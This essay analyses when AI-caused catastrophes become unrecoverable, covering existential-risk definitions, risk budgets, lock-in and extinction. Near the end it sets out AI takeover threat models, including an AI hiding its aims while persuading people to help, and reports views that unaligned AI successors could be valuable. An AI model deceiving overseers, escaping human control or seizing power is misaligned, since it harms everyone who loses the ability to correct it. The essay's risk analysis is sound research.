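# What makes an AI-caused catastrophe unrecoverable

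## What the question is and why risk budgets depend on it

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to disasters such as engineered pandemics, failures of essential infrastructure and the loss of human control over AI systems. People would recover from some of these disasters but not from others, either because nobody survived or because the survivors had lost the means to rebuild or the power to decide their own future. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of the value humanity could expect of its future, through extinction or in some other way. The distinction between recoverable and unrecoverable disasters matters for recent proposals to cap the catastrophic risk that AI developers may impose, because such a cap means little until someone decides which disasters count toward it.

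Imagine two pandemics, each caused by a pathogen that somebody designed with the help of an AI system. Each kills a billion people within two years. In the first, governments and farming nearly collapse, but a century later the world is as populous and rich as before and free to choose what to do next. After the second, the world never recovers. For as long as the species lasts, people live in conditions much worse than ours and cannot change them. The death toll is the same, so what makes the second disaster so much worse?

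### Existential catastrophe, global catastrophe and extinction

The usual definitions of existential risk come from two philosophers. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined it as a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early, or that its potential to develop in desirable ways will suffer "permanent and drastic destruction". Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential risks more briefly as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The existential catastrophe is the destruction itself, and the risk is the chance of it. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent, since an extinct humanity has no potential left.

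"Potential" is a vague word, and Greaves argues that on its best reading it is equivalent to expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probability. Suppose there are only two possible futures, a flourishing one worth 100 units and a ruined one worth nothing. If the flourishing future has a probability of 80 percent, the expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. The two pandemics cause equal numbers of deaths, so we can leave the deaths out of the comparison. If the flourishing future still has a probability of 72 percent after the first pandemic, expected value drops from 80 to 72, a loss of 10 percent. If a well-informed observer would give it only 4 percent after the second, expected value drops from 80 to 4, a loss of 95 percent.

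On this approach, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Greaves leaves the fraction deliberately vague but mentions 90 percent and 50 percent as reasonable choices. The second pandemic meets both thresholds, and the first meets neither. The second still counts despite the remaining 4 percent. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord as including cases with "some remote chance of recovery", though it is hard to say how remote that chance must be for a loss to count as "permanent".

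The threshold for a global catastrophe is much lower. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković offered rough limits, which *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* reproduces: a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage would not qualify, one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage would, and the cases in between are vague. Both pandemics exceed that threshold a hundred times over. Bostrom sorts risks by scope (how many people and generations they affect) and by severity. He classes a risk as existential only if the harm is "crushing" and reaches all or almost all future generations. This excludes a global dark age and a short-lived global tyranny. Ord likewise excludes new dark ages, "terrible though they would be".

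*Venn diagrams* points out that some existential catastrophes would involve no sudden rise in deaths or economic damage, so existential catastrophes are not simply the largest global ones. One of Ord's examples is a world that permanently commits itself to a single fundamentalist religion. Nobody would record this as a disaster, and most people alive at the time might welcome it.

Extinction is the clearest kind of existential catastrophe. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion. His argument assumes that the surviving 1 percent would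 eventually rebuild. If they never did, the first war might be nearly as great a loss as extinction, which is why Greaves finds it too narrow to define existential catastrophe in terms of extinction. That definition would leave out a humanity reduced to subsistence that never regains advanced technology, and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently.

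### What a risk budget is

A risk budget is a limit on the total probability-weighted harm that a programme may impose over a stated period. The amount of the budget that each possible catastrophe uses up is called its charge. Engineers already divide risk in this way. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for tracking the risk of an AI system while it is in use, sets separate maximums for the risk from data, hardware and models. It adds these maximums into one budget and continuously estimates how much of it each component is using.

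An early, informal version of a risk budget, called "risk contracts", was modeled on carbon trading. People would hold tradable allowances of risk to humanity, and anyone who wanted to run an experiment that might destroy the world would first have to buy enough of them. Critics objected that nobody can measure such probabilities, and that people who trust a risk model tend to take more of the risks it leaves out. The proposer replied that a budget needs only upper bounds, like those rocket engineers calculate when they decide how many backup components to install. That reply is persuasive for rockets, because engineers can test the parts until they fail, but nobody has comparable data on the loss of a civilization.

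*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes a risk budget set by the government. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much risk each company will create over a coming period, and a weighted average of their estimates would decide whether the company complies. The example limit is 1 percent existential risk per company per month. A developer could also set a budget for itself, but the 166 experts who responded to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

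Many existing limits on AI are capability thresholds, under which any model that can do a specified thing, such as give expert help with a weapon, counts as too dangerous. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* contrasts these with thresholds that directly set how much risk is too much, which are more principled but harder to evaluate. A risk budget also adds the risks up, which matters because the public bears the combined risk from all developers. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, complains that developers' incompatible methods make it hard to see the overall risk or each developer's share of it.

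A risk budget needs a unit of measurement. The AI Futures Project uses the probability of a named event. AIGI sorts systems into tiers by expected harm, which could mean expected deaths or expected financial loss. A budget could also use lost expected value, which directly includes the long-term future but requires the regulator to take a position on contested ethical questions, such as how much the existence of future people matters.

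The period a risk figure covers changes its meaning just as much. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of such caps, Gan (2026) calculates that a constant hazard of 1 percent a month comes to about 11 percent over a year. Over five years it would reach about 45 percent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, notes that a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome over five years would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks. The AI Futures Project concedes that its limit is enormously high and compares it with the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule, which allows at most one chance in a billion of a catastrophic failure per aircraft flight-hour. The two figures differ by a factor of ten million before adjusting for the different periods they cover. An aircraft flying continuously for a month would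 accumulate about 730 flight-hours, so over equal periods the factor is nearer 14,000. The group defends its limit with a worked example in which development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and the regime lowers that to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

Slow catastrophes complicate the choice of period. The point of no return, when recovery becomes very improbable, may come decades before anyone sees the damage. Convergence Analysis notes that Ord's estimates for the next hundred years count a delayed catastrophe if its point of no return falls within the century. A regulator who counted only visible damage would judge a company to be within its monthly limit even in the month when it made a later disaster unavoidable.

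### Which failures count

Suppose one AI programme has a 1 percent chance of causing the first pandemic and another has a 1 percent chance of causing the second. If the budget counts expected deaths, each programme uses 10 million. If it covers only existential catastrophe, the second programme counts for nearly the full 1 percent and the first for much less. Under the definition in Gan's model, where the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, neither pandemic would count unless it led to such a loss. These budgets differ because they are meant to limit different things, so whoever sets a budget has to state which failures it covers.

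Nuclear regulation handles a similar problem by setting separate limits for different outcomes. The compilation *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists the limits of the international nuclear safety group INSAG as one in 100,000 per year for damage to a reactor's core and one in a million per year for a large release of radioactive material. The second limit is ten times stricter because a release causes harm outside the plant. The AI Futures Project wants something comparable for AI, with several thresholds ranging from catastrophic risk to extinction. Separate limits also prevent a problem that *CENTRY* describes for its own components, where unused budget in one can mask an excess in another. With a single pooled budget, a company could offset a higher chance of permanent ruin by having fewer recoverable accidents.

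Setting a separate limit for irreversible failures requires a list of them, and four outcomes recur in the literature. Human extinction means that no humans remain. In a collapse without recovery, humans survive but civilization never regains the capacity for a good long-term future. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses its influence over the course of civilization and every realistic way to regain it, whether or not people live well. Lock-in means that some feature of society, such as its ruling values, becomes very unlikely ever to leave a narrow range.

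*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses close equivalents of the first three and stresses that they can overlap. It also concludes that avoiding one of these outcomes does not show that humanity has avoided the others. For example, a population can survive and prosper but no longer have a say in its future. Ord uses "lock-in" more broadly than this report does, describing every existential catastrophe, including extinction, as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Here the term applies only to a society that still exists, and a locked-in feature may be good, bad or trivial. Lock-in is an existential catastrophe only if it forfeits most of the future's expected value.

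Recoverability is the probability that a catastrophe, once it has happened, leads to none of the permanent outcomes. To count the second pandemic more heavily against a risk budget than the first, an assessor has to estimate that probability in advance, and so must know what it depends on. The example of the two pandemics doesn't specify this, and there are three ways to fill it in.

The second pandemic may have been unrecoverable because its pathogen was different and returned in every generation to kill people who tried to live in cities. In that case, recoverability is a property of the event. Alternatively, the pathogens may have been identical, but the second struck a world without food reserves, spare engineers or working governments. Recoverability would then depend on the capacities of the surviving civilization. A third possibility is that the survivors of the second pandemic kept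 their farms and engineers, but during the emergency they had handed decisions to institutions that nobody could later overrule. The loss would then be unrecoverable because of the options it closed off.

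## What "permanent" means

Extinction, collapse without recovery, permanent disempowerment and lock-in count as irreversible only if they last. An assessor cannot wait until the end of history to see whether a disaster lasted, so a usable definition of "permanent" has to rely on what people could know at the time and allow for some doubt about whether recovery will come.

### Three readings of an irreversible loss

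By one definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if the future actually turns out far worse because of it. A world dictatorship that fell after ten years and did no lasting damage would therefore not count, even if recovery seemed hopeless at first. People can estimate beforehand how likely an event is to meet this definition, but they cannot be certain.

The test also covers some events that hardly anyone would call catastrophes. In Greaves's example, someone helps a person across the road, and the small delay affects which people are later conceived. A century later, one of them sets up a permanent dictatorship, so the test counts the help as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but harmless, because refusing to help was just as likely to end in disaster, so nobody has a reason to act differently. Counting only the harm within the event itself would exclude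 the road crossing, but it would also exclude the real existential catastrophes, since most of their harm comes long afterwards.

Measuring the loss of expected value avoids the problem. Helping someone across the road doesn't change the expected value of the future, because nobody can foresee whether the effects will be good or bad, but a takeover by a well-armed dictator lowers it immediately.

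A loss could also mean that the best future still possible has become worse. Someone who skips a party may lose the chance of a lifelong relationship with a person they would have met there. Possibilities can close but not reopen, so every such loss is irreversible by definition. But almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Greaves points out that even after human extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom, so extinction wouldn't make the best possible future worse. Restricting the test to realistic possibilities would help, but a realistic possibility is just one that is probable enough, so the definition would again depend on probabilities.

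Ord considers a variant that measures how well things would go if humanity followed the best course open to it. Greaves objects that people worry about many of these scenarios because they don't expect humanity to follow that course. For example, a global dictatorship looks much less serious if we assume that its rulers will do the right thing.

There is another reason not to require that return be impossible. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, notes that the rulers of a stable regime could change their minds at any time. If they never do, the people living under the regime are as badly off as if change were impossible.

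### The expected-value test

Greaves prefers the reading based on expected value and states it as an inequality. Let *V* be the value of the future, *C* the possible catastrophe, and *X* the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. Then *C* is an existential catastrophe if

E[*V*] − E[*V* | *C*] > α × (E[*V*] − E[*V* | *X*])

The left side is the expected value lost if *C* happens. The bracket on the right is the loss from immediate extinction, and α is the fraction of it that the loss from *C* must exceed. The 90 percent and 50 percent thresholds from the two pandemics correspond to α = 0.9 and α = 0.5.

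The comparison with extinction keeps irrelevant value out of the calculation. Suppose that distant aliens will enjoy lives worth 900 units whatever happens on Earth, and that humanity's future is worth 100. Human extinction would reduce the total by only 10 percent, but it would still be a complete loss of what was at stake for humanity. The comparison assumes that extinction would be enormously bad. Greaves acknowledges that this is false on some ethical views, and that anyone who holds one would need a different benchmark.

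Greaves applies the test to a "dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world and is highly likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 percent chance that somebody will overthrow it. The best possible future is as good as it was before, so the takeover would not count as a loss under a test based on that future. For the expected-value test, suppose that a free future is worth 100, a lasting dictatorship 2 and extinction 0, and that everyone expected a free future before the takeover. Expected value afterwards is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98. The takeover lowers expected value by 97.02 units, so it is an existential catastrophe whether the threshold is 90 or 50.

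If the chance of escape is *q*, the loss is 98 × (1 − *q*). The takeover no longer counts as existential once *q* reaches about 8 percent if α is 0.9, or about 49 percent if α is 0.5.

| Chance of escape | Expected value after takeover | Loss | Existential at α = 0.9? | Existential at α = 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 98.00 | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 2.98 | 97.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 8% | 9.84 | 90.16 | Yes | Yes |
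| 10% | 11.80 | 88.20 | No | Yes |
| 25% | 26.50 | 73.50 | No | Yes |
| 50% | 51.00 | 49.00 | No | No |

At α = 0.9, raising the chance of escape from 8 to 10 percent changes the classification from existential to not existential, although it reduces the loss by less than 2 units. The classification also depends on how bad the regime is. A dictatorship worth 15 units with no chance of escape would be permanent but not existential at α = 0.9, because the loss would be only 85 units.

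### A lock-in that nobody knows about

In a case that Greaves calls "secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over the world and powerful AI technology makes its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else has reason to hope that the resistance will win. If people later discover that its rule is permanent, then intuitively the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and the discovery only informed them about it.

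A careless version of the expected-value test would instead count the discovery itself as an existential catastrophe, because it sharply lowers expected value. Suppose that before the discovery, people's evidence supported only a 10 percent probability that the regime was permanent. With the same values as before, 2 for a permanent regime and 100 for a free future, expected value was 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.2. The discovery raises the probability of permanence to 99 percent, so expected value drops to 2.98, a loss of about 97 percent.

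The mistake comes from *conditioning*, the ordinary way of updating probabilities on new information. Conditioning on the discovery means estimating how good the future is likely to be, given that people have found this evidence. Most worlds in which they find it are worlds where the regime really is permanent, so the estimate is bleak. *Counterfactual imaging* means estimating what the discovery would change, by adding it to each world that lacks it and leaving the past alone. Adding the evidence doesn't make a regime permanent, just as forcing a barometer's needle down doesn't cause a storm. People under a vulnerable regime would have misleading evidence about it, but the probability of permanence stays at 10 percent and expected value stays at 90.2.

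Greaves favors imaging but doesn't think conditioning would lead people to waste resources here, since they cannot make the bad discovery less likely without also giving up the chance of good news. A risk budget gives a stronger reason to prefer imaging. If a regulator counted the discovery of evidence for a lock-in against developers' budgets, they would have an incentive not to look for it.

Even with imaging, the assessor has to decide how to describe the takeover. Suppose that expected value was 100 units beforehand and that, on the public evidence, any such regime had a 10 percent chance of being permanent. Under the description "a dictatorship takes over", the takeover lowers expected value by 9.8 units. Under "a dictatorship takes over and its rule is permanent", it lowers expected value by 98. An assessor who described only what was outwardly visible would therefore miss the existential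 catastrophe.

Objective chances offer a way around this problem. The regime's technology makes its survival almost certain whether or not anyone knows about it, so the chance of a good future drops at the takeover. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) uses objective probabilities in its definition. Greaves argues that these can't be the chances of fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future always had a probability of 1. They would have to be more like the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, which President Kennedy put at between one in three and even. But it is unclear which level of description, from chemistry to social science, such chances should come from. Greaves therefore leans toward probabilities based on evidence, which is all an assessor has to go on.

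Evidence-based probabilities also have to come from the right date. If everyone has known since 2010 that a permanent dictatorship took power that year, the probabilities of 2023 already reflect this fact, so supposing that it happened doesn't change them. Greaves suggests using the probabilities people had before the takeover.

### How long a loss has to last

Some losses are as large as extinction but temporary. In an example called "short-lived astronomical suffering", a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people in the 21st century and has them tortured for their entire lives. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. If the suffering is worth −100 and the rest of the future is worth 100, the sadist lowers expected value from 100 to 0. Extinction would cause the same loss, so the event counts as an existential catastrophe under the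 inequality above.

To exclude such cases, Greaves adds the condition that the loss must be permanent. One way to check this is to move the starting date forward and ask, at each later time, whether the event still removes a large fraction of the value that would otherwise lie ahead. The sadist's torture may do so in 2100 but doesn't in 2201, because people then have the same future ahead of them as they would have had without the sadist. Under a dictatorship with a small chance of escape, the expected loss remains large at every date. Greaves concedes that the sadist is unrealistic and presents the condition as a way to focus on the cases that actually worry people. The condition doesn't measure how bad an event is, so a risk budget that covered only permanent losses would leave out the torture, even though on these numbers it is as bad as extinction.

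"Permanent" can't mean "forever", because the heat death of the universe will eventually end human life whatever happens before then. Greaves takes it to mean across the whole of humanity's possible future. Forethought's looser standard is whether an effect can be expected to last for a "meaningful fraction" of civilization's lifetime. By that standard, whether a 1,000-year dictatorship counts as permanent depends on how long civilization lasts, since it would take up a tenth of a 10,000-year future but only a thousandth of a million-year one.

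A bad regime can end without the world recovering. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian government that rules for thousands of years with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano makes farming impossible for decades and everyone dies. The takeover, not the eruption, did most of the damage. Ord expects all dystopias to end eventually, but thinks extinction or collapse is much more likely to follow than a return to a good path. The escape probability in the inequality must therefore be the chance of a return to a good path, which may be far smaller than the chance that the regime falls.

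Failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that a loss is permanent. A dictatorship with a 0.1 percent chance of falling each year has a 90 percent chance of surviving its first century, by which time many people might call it permanent. Yet its chance of lasting 10,000 years is only about 1 in 22,000. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend that an assessment that measures non-recovery by some date report only that. A claim of irreversibility needs a further argument about why the realistic ways to recover would remain unavailable.

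A regime could be permanent if it becomes harder to remove over time. Forethought describes rulers who secure their power for 10 years, use those years to secure another 20, and use those to secure another 40. It calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the regime has a 10 percent chance of falling in the first period, and that this risk halves in each later period. Its chance of never falling is then about 81 percent. If the risk stayed at 10 percent in every period, the regime would be certain to fall eventually. The first period looks the same in both cases, so observers could not tell from it which kind of regime they faced. The point of no return may also come before the rulers have any means of staying in power indefinitely, such as AI systems that enforce their laws.

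Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish between an outcome and its probability. They argue that a low estimated chance of recovery does not make a collapse irreversible, just as a low chance of survival is not extinction. Their approach is closer to measuring the value actually lost, but it conflicts with Greaves's test, under which the takeover is an existential catastrophe on the day it happens because the chance of recovery is so small. The disagreement is mostly about when to use the term. On either approach, an assessor deciding in advance has to estimate the same 1 percent chance of recovery.

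### How to describe a rescue

Suppose the resistance, which had a 1 percent chance of success, overthrows the dictatorship. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use a case like this to criticize Bostrom's phrase "permanent and drastic destruction". If the takeover was an existential catastrophe, it doesn't fit the phrase, because the loss of potential wasn't permanent. If it wasn't one, the term leaves out the kind of event that people should try to prevent.

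They solve this by treating the takeover and the rescue as separate events. The takeover was an existential catastrophe, and the rescue was an *existential eucatastrophe*, an event that leaves much more expected value than there was before. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope". In the worked example, the rescue raises expected value from 2.98 to 100. Their real examples are the origin of life and perhaps the rise of multicellular organisms and of intelligence.

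This description has the advantage that a lucky outcome doesn't change the risk that was taken. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody still took a risk, and a developer who caused the takeover would still have used up its risk budget despite the rescue. For the same reason, Greaves's permanence condition has to depend on the evidence available at the time of the takeover. Otherwise the rescue would mean that the takeover had never been a catastrophe.

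Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that if humanity enters the regime and later loses its slight chance of escape, it has suffered two existential catastrophes, each of which destroyed most of the remaining expected value. Whether the second loss is that large depends on how much a lasting dictatorship is worth. If it is worth 2 of the original 100 units, losing a 1 percent chance of escape lowers expected value from 2.98 to 2, a drop of about a third. If it is worth nothing, the same loss destroys all the remaining expected value and counts as existential at any threshold. In both cases the loss is at most 1 of the original 100 units, so counting existential catastrophes is a poor way to add up harm.

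A similar problem arises when people already expect a bad outcome. Greaves notes that if such an outcome is almost certain, its arrival may not count as an existential catastrophe, while avoiding it would be a eucatastrophe. Suppose the takeover already had a probability of 90 percent. Expected value beforehand was then 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 2.98 = 12.68, so the takeover destroys about 77 percent of it, which is below the threshold of α = 0.9. A regulator who applied that threshold would become more lenient as the outlook got worse. Fixing the baseline when the budget is set would prevent this.

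### Whether the category is worth keeping

Arepo (2022) argues in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* that "unrecoverable" is an unnecessary category. If it means only that recovery is improbable, humanity might already be in an unrecoverable state, since on some assumptions the chance of reaching a very good future is already low. Arepo would rather estimate how much each setback, even one as small as the 2008 financial crisis, changes the chance of reaching such a future.

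Greaves's test partly answers this because it applies only to events that lower expected value, so poor prospects are not a catastrophe unless something made them poor. But Arepo is right that the label cannot replace an estimate of the chance of escape. Takeovers with escape chances of 8 and 10 percent are nearly equally bad, even if the threshold falls between them.

The label can also hide permanent losses too small to qualify. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical world government that would remove a 1 percent risk of extinction from bioterrorism but permanently reduce the value of civilization by 5 percent. If a future without that reduction is worth 100, expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Anyone who considered only existential risk would choose the government and lose 4 units of expected value. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*,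 a forum post presenting the same argument, suggests that most lasting lock-ins might leave the world less than 10 percent as good as it would otherwise have been. Those lock-ins would count as existential catastrophes, so the label would miss less of the permanent loss. Whether this is true depends on which values and institutions become fixed.

Irreversibility comes in degrees. Calling a catastrophe irreversible means that recovery within some period is too unlikely to bring the expected loss below some threshold. People can reasonably disagree about the probability, the period and the threshold.

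## Human extinction

Humanity cannot recover from extinction, whereas a dictatorship may fall and the survivors of a collapse may rebuild. The main reason for ranking extinction so far above other disasters, however, is the long future it prevents, and something other than humanity might still bring about such a future. The size of the loss therefore depends on what happens after people are gone.

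### What has to die out

The simplest definition of extinction is the end of the species *Homo sapiens*. Greaves rejects it as a definition of existential catastrophe, partly because every species dies out eventually, so only a premature extinction is a catastrophe. The definition would also count people slowly evolving into a different species, even though that might not lose anything of value. The same could be true if genetically enhanced descendants or AI systems took our place. Greaves thinks humans matter so much because they combine a high degree of sentience (the capacity for well-being and suffering) with the intelligence to develop technology and perhaps settle other planets.

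Greaves settles on the wording "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Humanity would not be extinct if people had moved to other planets before the Earth became uninhabitable.

Greaves's definition adds sentience to Bostrom's wording. If machines with no feelings outlived us, intelligent life would have survived by Bostrom's definition but not by Greaves's. But Greaves allows that such machines might create large numbers of other beings with good lives, in which case human extinction need not be an existential catastrophe.

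Neither wording works well if Earth-originating intelligent life ends and then begins again, as it would if everyone died and the descendants of raccoons built cities 100 million years later. It is simpler to say that humanity went extinct, since neither we nor anything we made survived, and to count the later civilization when estimating how much was lost.

### Who might replace humanity

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill writes that another civilization would probably replace ours if humans died out. If most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a more than 50 percent chance that another species would develop intelligence and technology and rebuild civilization while the Earth was still habitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50 percent. The region would stay empty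 only if neither happened, which has a probability of about 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent.

On these figures, preventing human extinction mostly affects who occupies the region rather than whether anyone does. How much that matters depends on how good the replacements would be. Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 units and an empty region is worth nothing.

| Value of a replacement civilization | Expected value after extinction | Loss from extinction |
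|---|---|---|
| 150 | 112.5 | −12.5 (a gain) |
| 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| −50 | −37.5 | 137.5 |

If the replacements would be as good as humanity on average, the loss from extinction is 25 units instead of 100, which is how MacAskill estimates that preventing extinction might be worth 75 percent less than it first seems. Extinction would be an improvement only if the replacements were worth more than about 133 units. MacAskill doesn't insist that the replacements would be as good as us, but says someone might assume so if they think the distant future is too hard to predict. He suspects that most readers expect nonhuman civilizations to be worse.

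Replacements also affect how other catastrophes compare with extinction. Greaves's test measures each catastrophe against the expected value lost through extinction, so extinction always counts as an existential catastrophe. Possible replacements make that loss smaller, which lets smaller losses pass the test. The dictatorship with a 50 percent chance of escape lowered expected value by 49 units, too little to count at either threshold. If extinction lowers it by only 25 units, the same dictatorship is nearly twice as bad as extinction and counts at both. This assumes that the dictatorship would last long enough to keep any replacement from arising.

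### How rare intelligence is

MacAskill's figures are rough judgments, and there is evidence that intelligence hardly ever evolves. It took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth, which may stay habitable for complex life for only another 0.8 to 1.3 billion years. Its appearance here doesn't show that planets like ours usually produce intelligence in time, because observers exist only on planets where it evolved. They would see a history like ours even if intelligence evolved almost nowhere else.

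In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues built a statistical model of four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. Each had an unknown but constant chance of happening per unit of time once the previous one had occurred. They assumed almost nothing about the average waiting times, then updated on the dates in the fossil record and corrected for the fact that observers exist only where every transition happened in time. The dates ruled out very short waiting times but not extremely long ones. In versions with three or four transitions, the model gave about 99 percent probability to waiting times so long that a planet like Earth would have less than a 1 percent chance of producing intelligence.

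This result depends heavily on how long a wait the model initially allows, and we cannot determine that from the fossil record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also acknowledge that the *self-indication assumption*, which treats our existence as evidence for theories that imply more observers, would undermine the result. They are wary of this assumption because it would also make us almost certain that the universe is enormous or infinite, whatever astronomers find.

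The result applies most directly to aliens, who would have to get through the whole series of transitions if they need similar ones. MacAskill's figure for aliens draws partly on Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021). *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* proposes that humans appeared early in the history of the universe because fast-expanding civilizations will eventually fill it, so anyone who finds it empty must have arisen before then. Nobody has seen any of these fast-expanding civilizations. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also start from the date at which humans appeared, but they conclude that we may be alone in the observable universe.

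A technological species could evolve more easily on Earth, since other mammals have already passed every transition except the last. If the chance per year is constant and a billion years remain, the odds are better than even only if the average wait is less than about 1.4 billion years. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, counts the last step as unlikely because a technological species could apparently have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years. The lack of an earlier one is weak evidence against MacAskill, because even with an average wait of 1.4 billion years, there would be about a 70 percent chance that none would appear in 500 million. However, an average wait of a trillion years fits the record just as well.

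In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) doubt that the last step, the evolution of human-like intelligence, was so hard. Crows and octopuses use tools, and human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our relatives. Humans may then have taken over the niche and driven the others to extinction. If so, our extinction could allow another species to evolve similar intelligence. The paper presents this as a testable alternative to the idea that intelligence is rare, not as a refutation of it.

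The chance of an empty region could therefore be far above 25 percent. If another species had a 10 percent chance of rebuilding civilization and aliens had a 10 percent chance of arriving, the chance of an empty region would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent. The two chances are also linked, because if intelligence is rare on Earth, it is probably rare elsewhere. Suppose they are equally likely to be both 90 percent or both 10 percent. Each then averages 50 percent, as in MacAskill's estimate, but the chance of an empty region is 0.5 × 1 percent + 0.5 × 81 percent = 41 percent.

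The cause of extinction matters too. In a footnote to *Better Futures*, the Forethought series that includes the essay, MacAskill warns that the most likely ways for intelligent life to end would also threaten the Earth's long-term habitability. A disease that killed only humans would leave other mammals to evolve, but an event that destroyed most animal life might not.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

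According to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), to cause extinction a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments where people live, and leave the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Extinction becomes unavoidable once the survivors are too few or too scattered to have enough children, even if some of them live for another 50 years. A disease that made everyone permanently infertile would also make extinction unavoidable, without killing anybody.

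Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, led a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. He describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. The team examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, not whether it would try.

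Vermeer estimates that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the human species, so extinction would require killing nearly everyone. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave only 5,000 out of 8 billion, it would have to kill about 99.99994 percent.

The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. They considered engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, although an AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, but they could not rule out deliberate, much more extreme warming. None of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need to acquire the goal of causing extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without human support.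 The team thought that an AI would fail if it lacked any of the four, but that somebody might plausibly build one that had them all, perhaps unintentionally.

The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI in control could take as long as it liked to find the last isolated communities. This argument depends on the AI staying in control, but if it did, the number of people who survived the first attack would matter much less. The catastrophe would become unrecoverable when humans lost control, which might happen while billions of people were still alive. If the AI then let them live, the outcome would be permanent disempowerment rather than extinction.

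### When the cause survives

An AI that met Vermeer's last condition would outlive humanity, which undermines the hope that aliens or a new species on Earth would replace us. MacAskill expects that an AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build a growing civilization, which would plausibly keep aliens out of our region. Mills and colleagues describe how the first organisms to fill a niche can stop later ones from evolving into it. An AI civilization could likewise prevent another species from arising on Earth, either deliberately or by using up the land.

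The loss then depends almost entirely on what the AI civilization is worth. If human civilization is worth 100 units, the loss is 10 if the AI civilization is worth 90, and 100 if it is worth nothing. By comparison, a pandemic that killed everyone but left a 75 percent chance of an equally good replacement would have an expected loss of 25. AI-caused extinction could thus be either much worse or much less bad than extinction from other causes.

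Some people would welcome AI successors. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that this idea has gained momentum, though some advocates explicitly oppose harming people. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the common assumption that AI systems without human goals would create little of value. The post suggests that this assumption may come from the stereotype of an AI that turns the universe into paper clips. That may explain why people hold the assumption, but it doesn't show that the assumption is wrong.

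How much would be lost if AI replaced humanity depends partly on whether the AI successors would be conscious. *Should The Future Be Human?* raises the possibility that anything smart enough to outcompete us would be at least as conscious as we are. But consciousness might instead arise in only a few kinds of information processing, and losing it forever might be a total loss. If a human future is worth 100 units, an even chance of a conscious AI civilization worth 80 and an unconscious one worth nothing has an expected value of 40, a loss of 60. If the successors turned out not to be conscious, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. *Thinking About Morally Valuable Unaligned AI* summarizes the work of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who takes seriously the idea that an unaligned AI could be a good successor but still thinks it better to build an aligned one.

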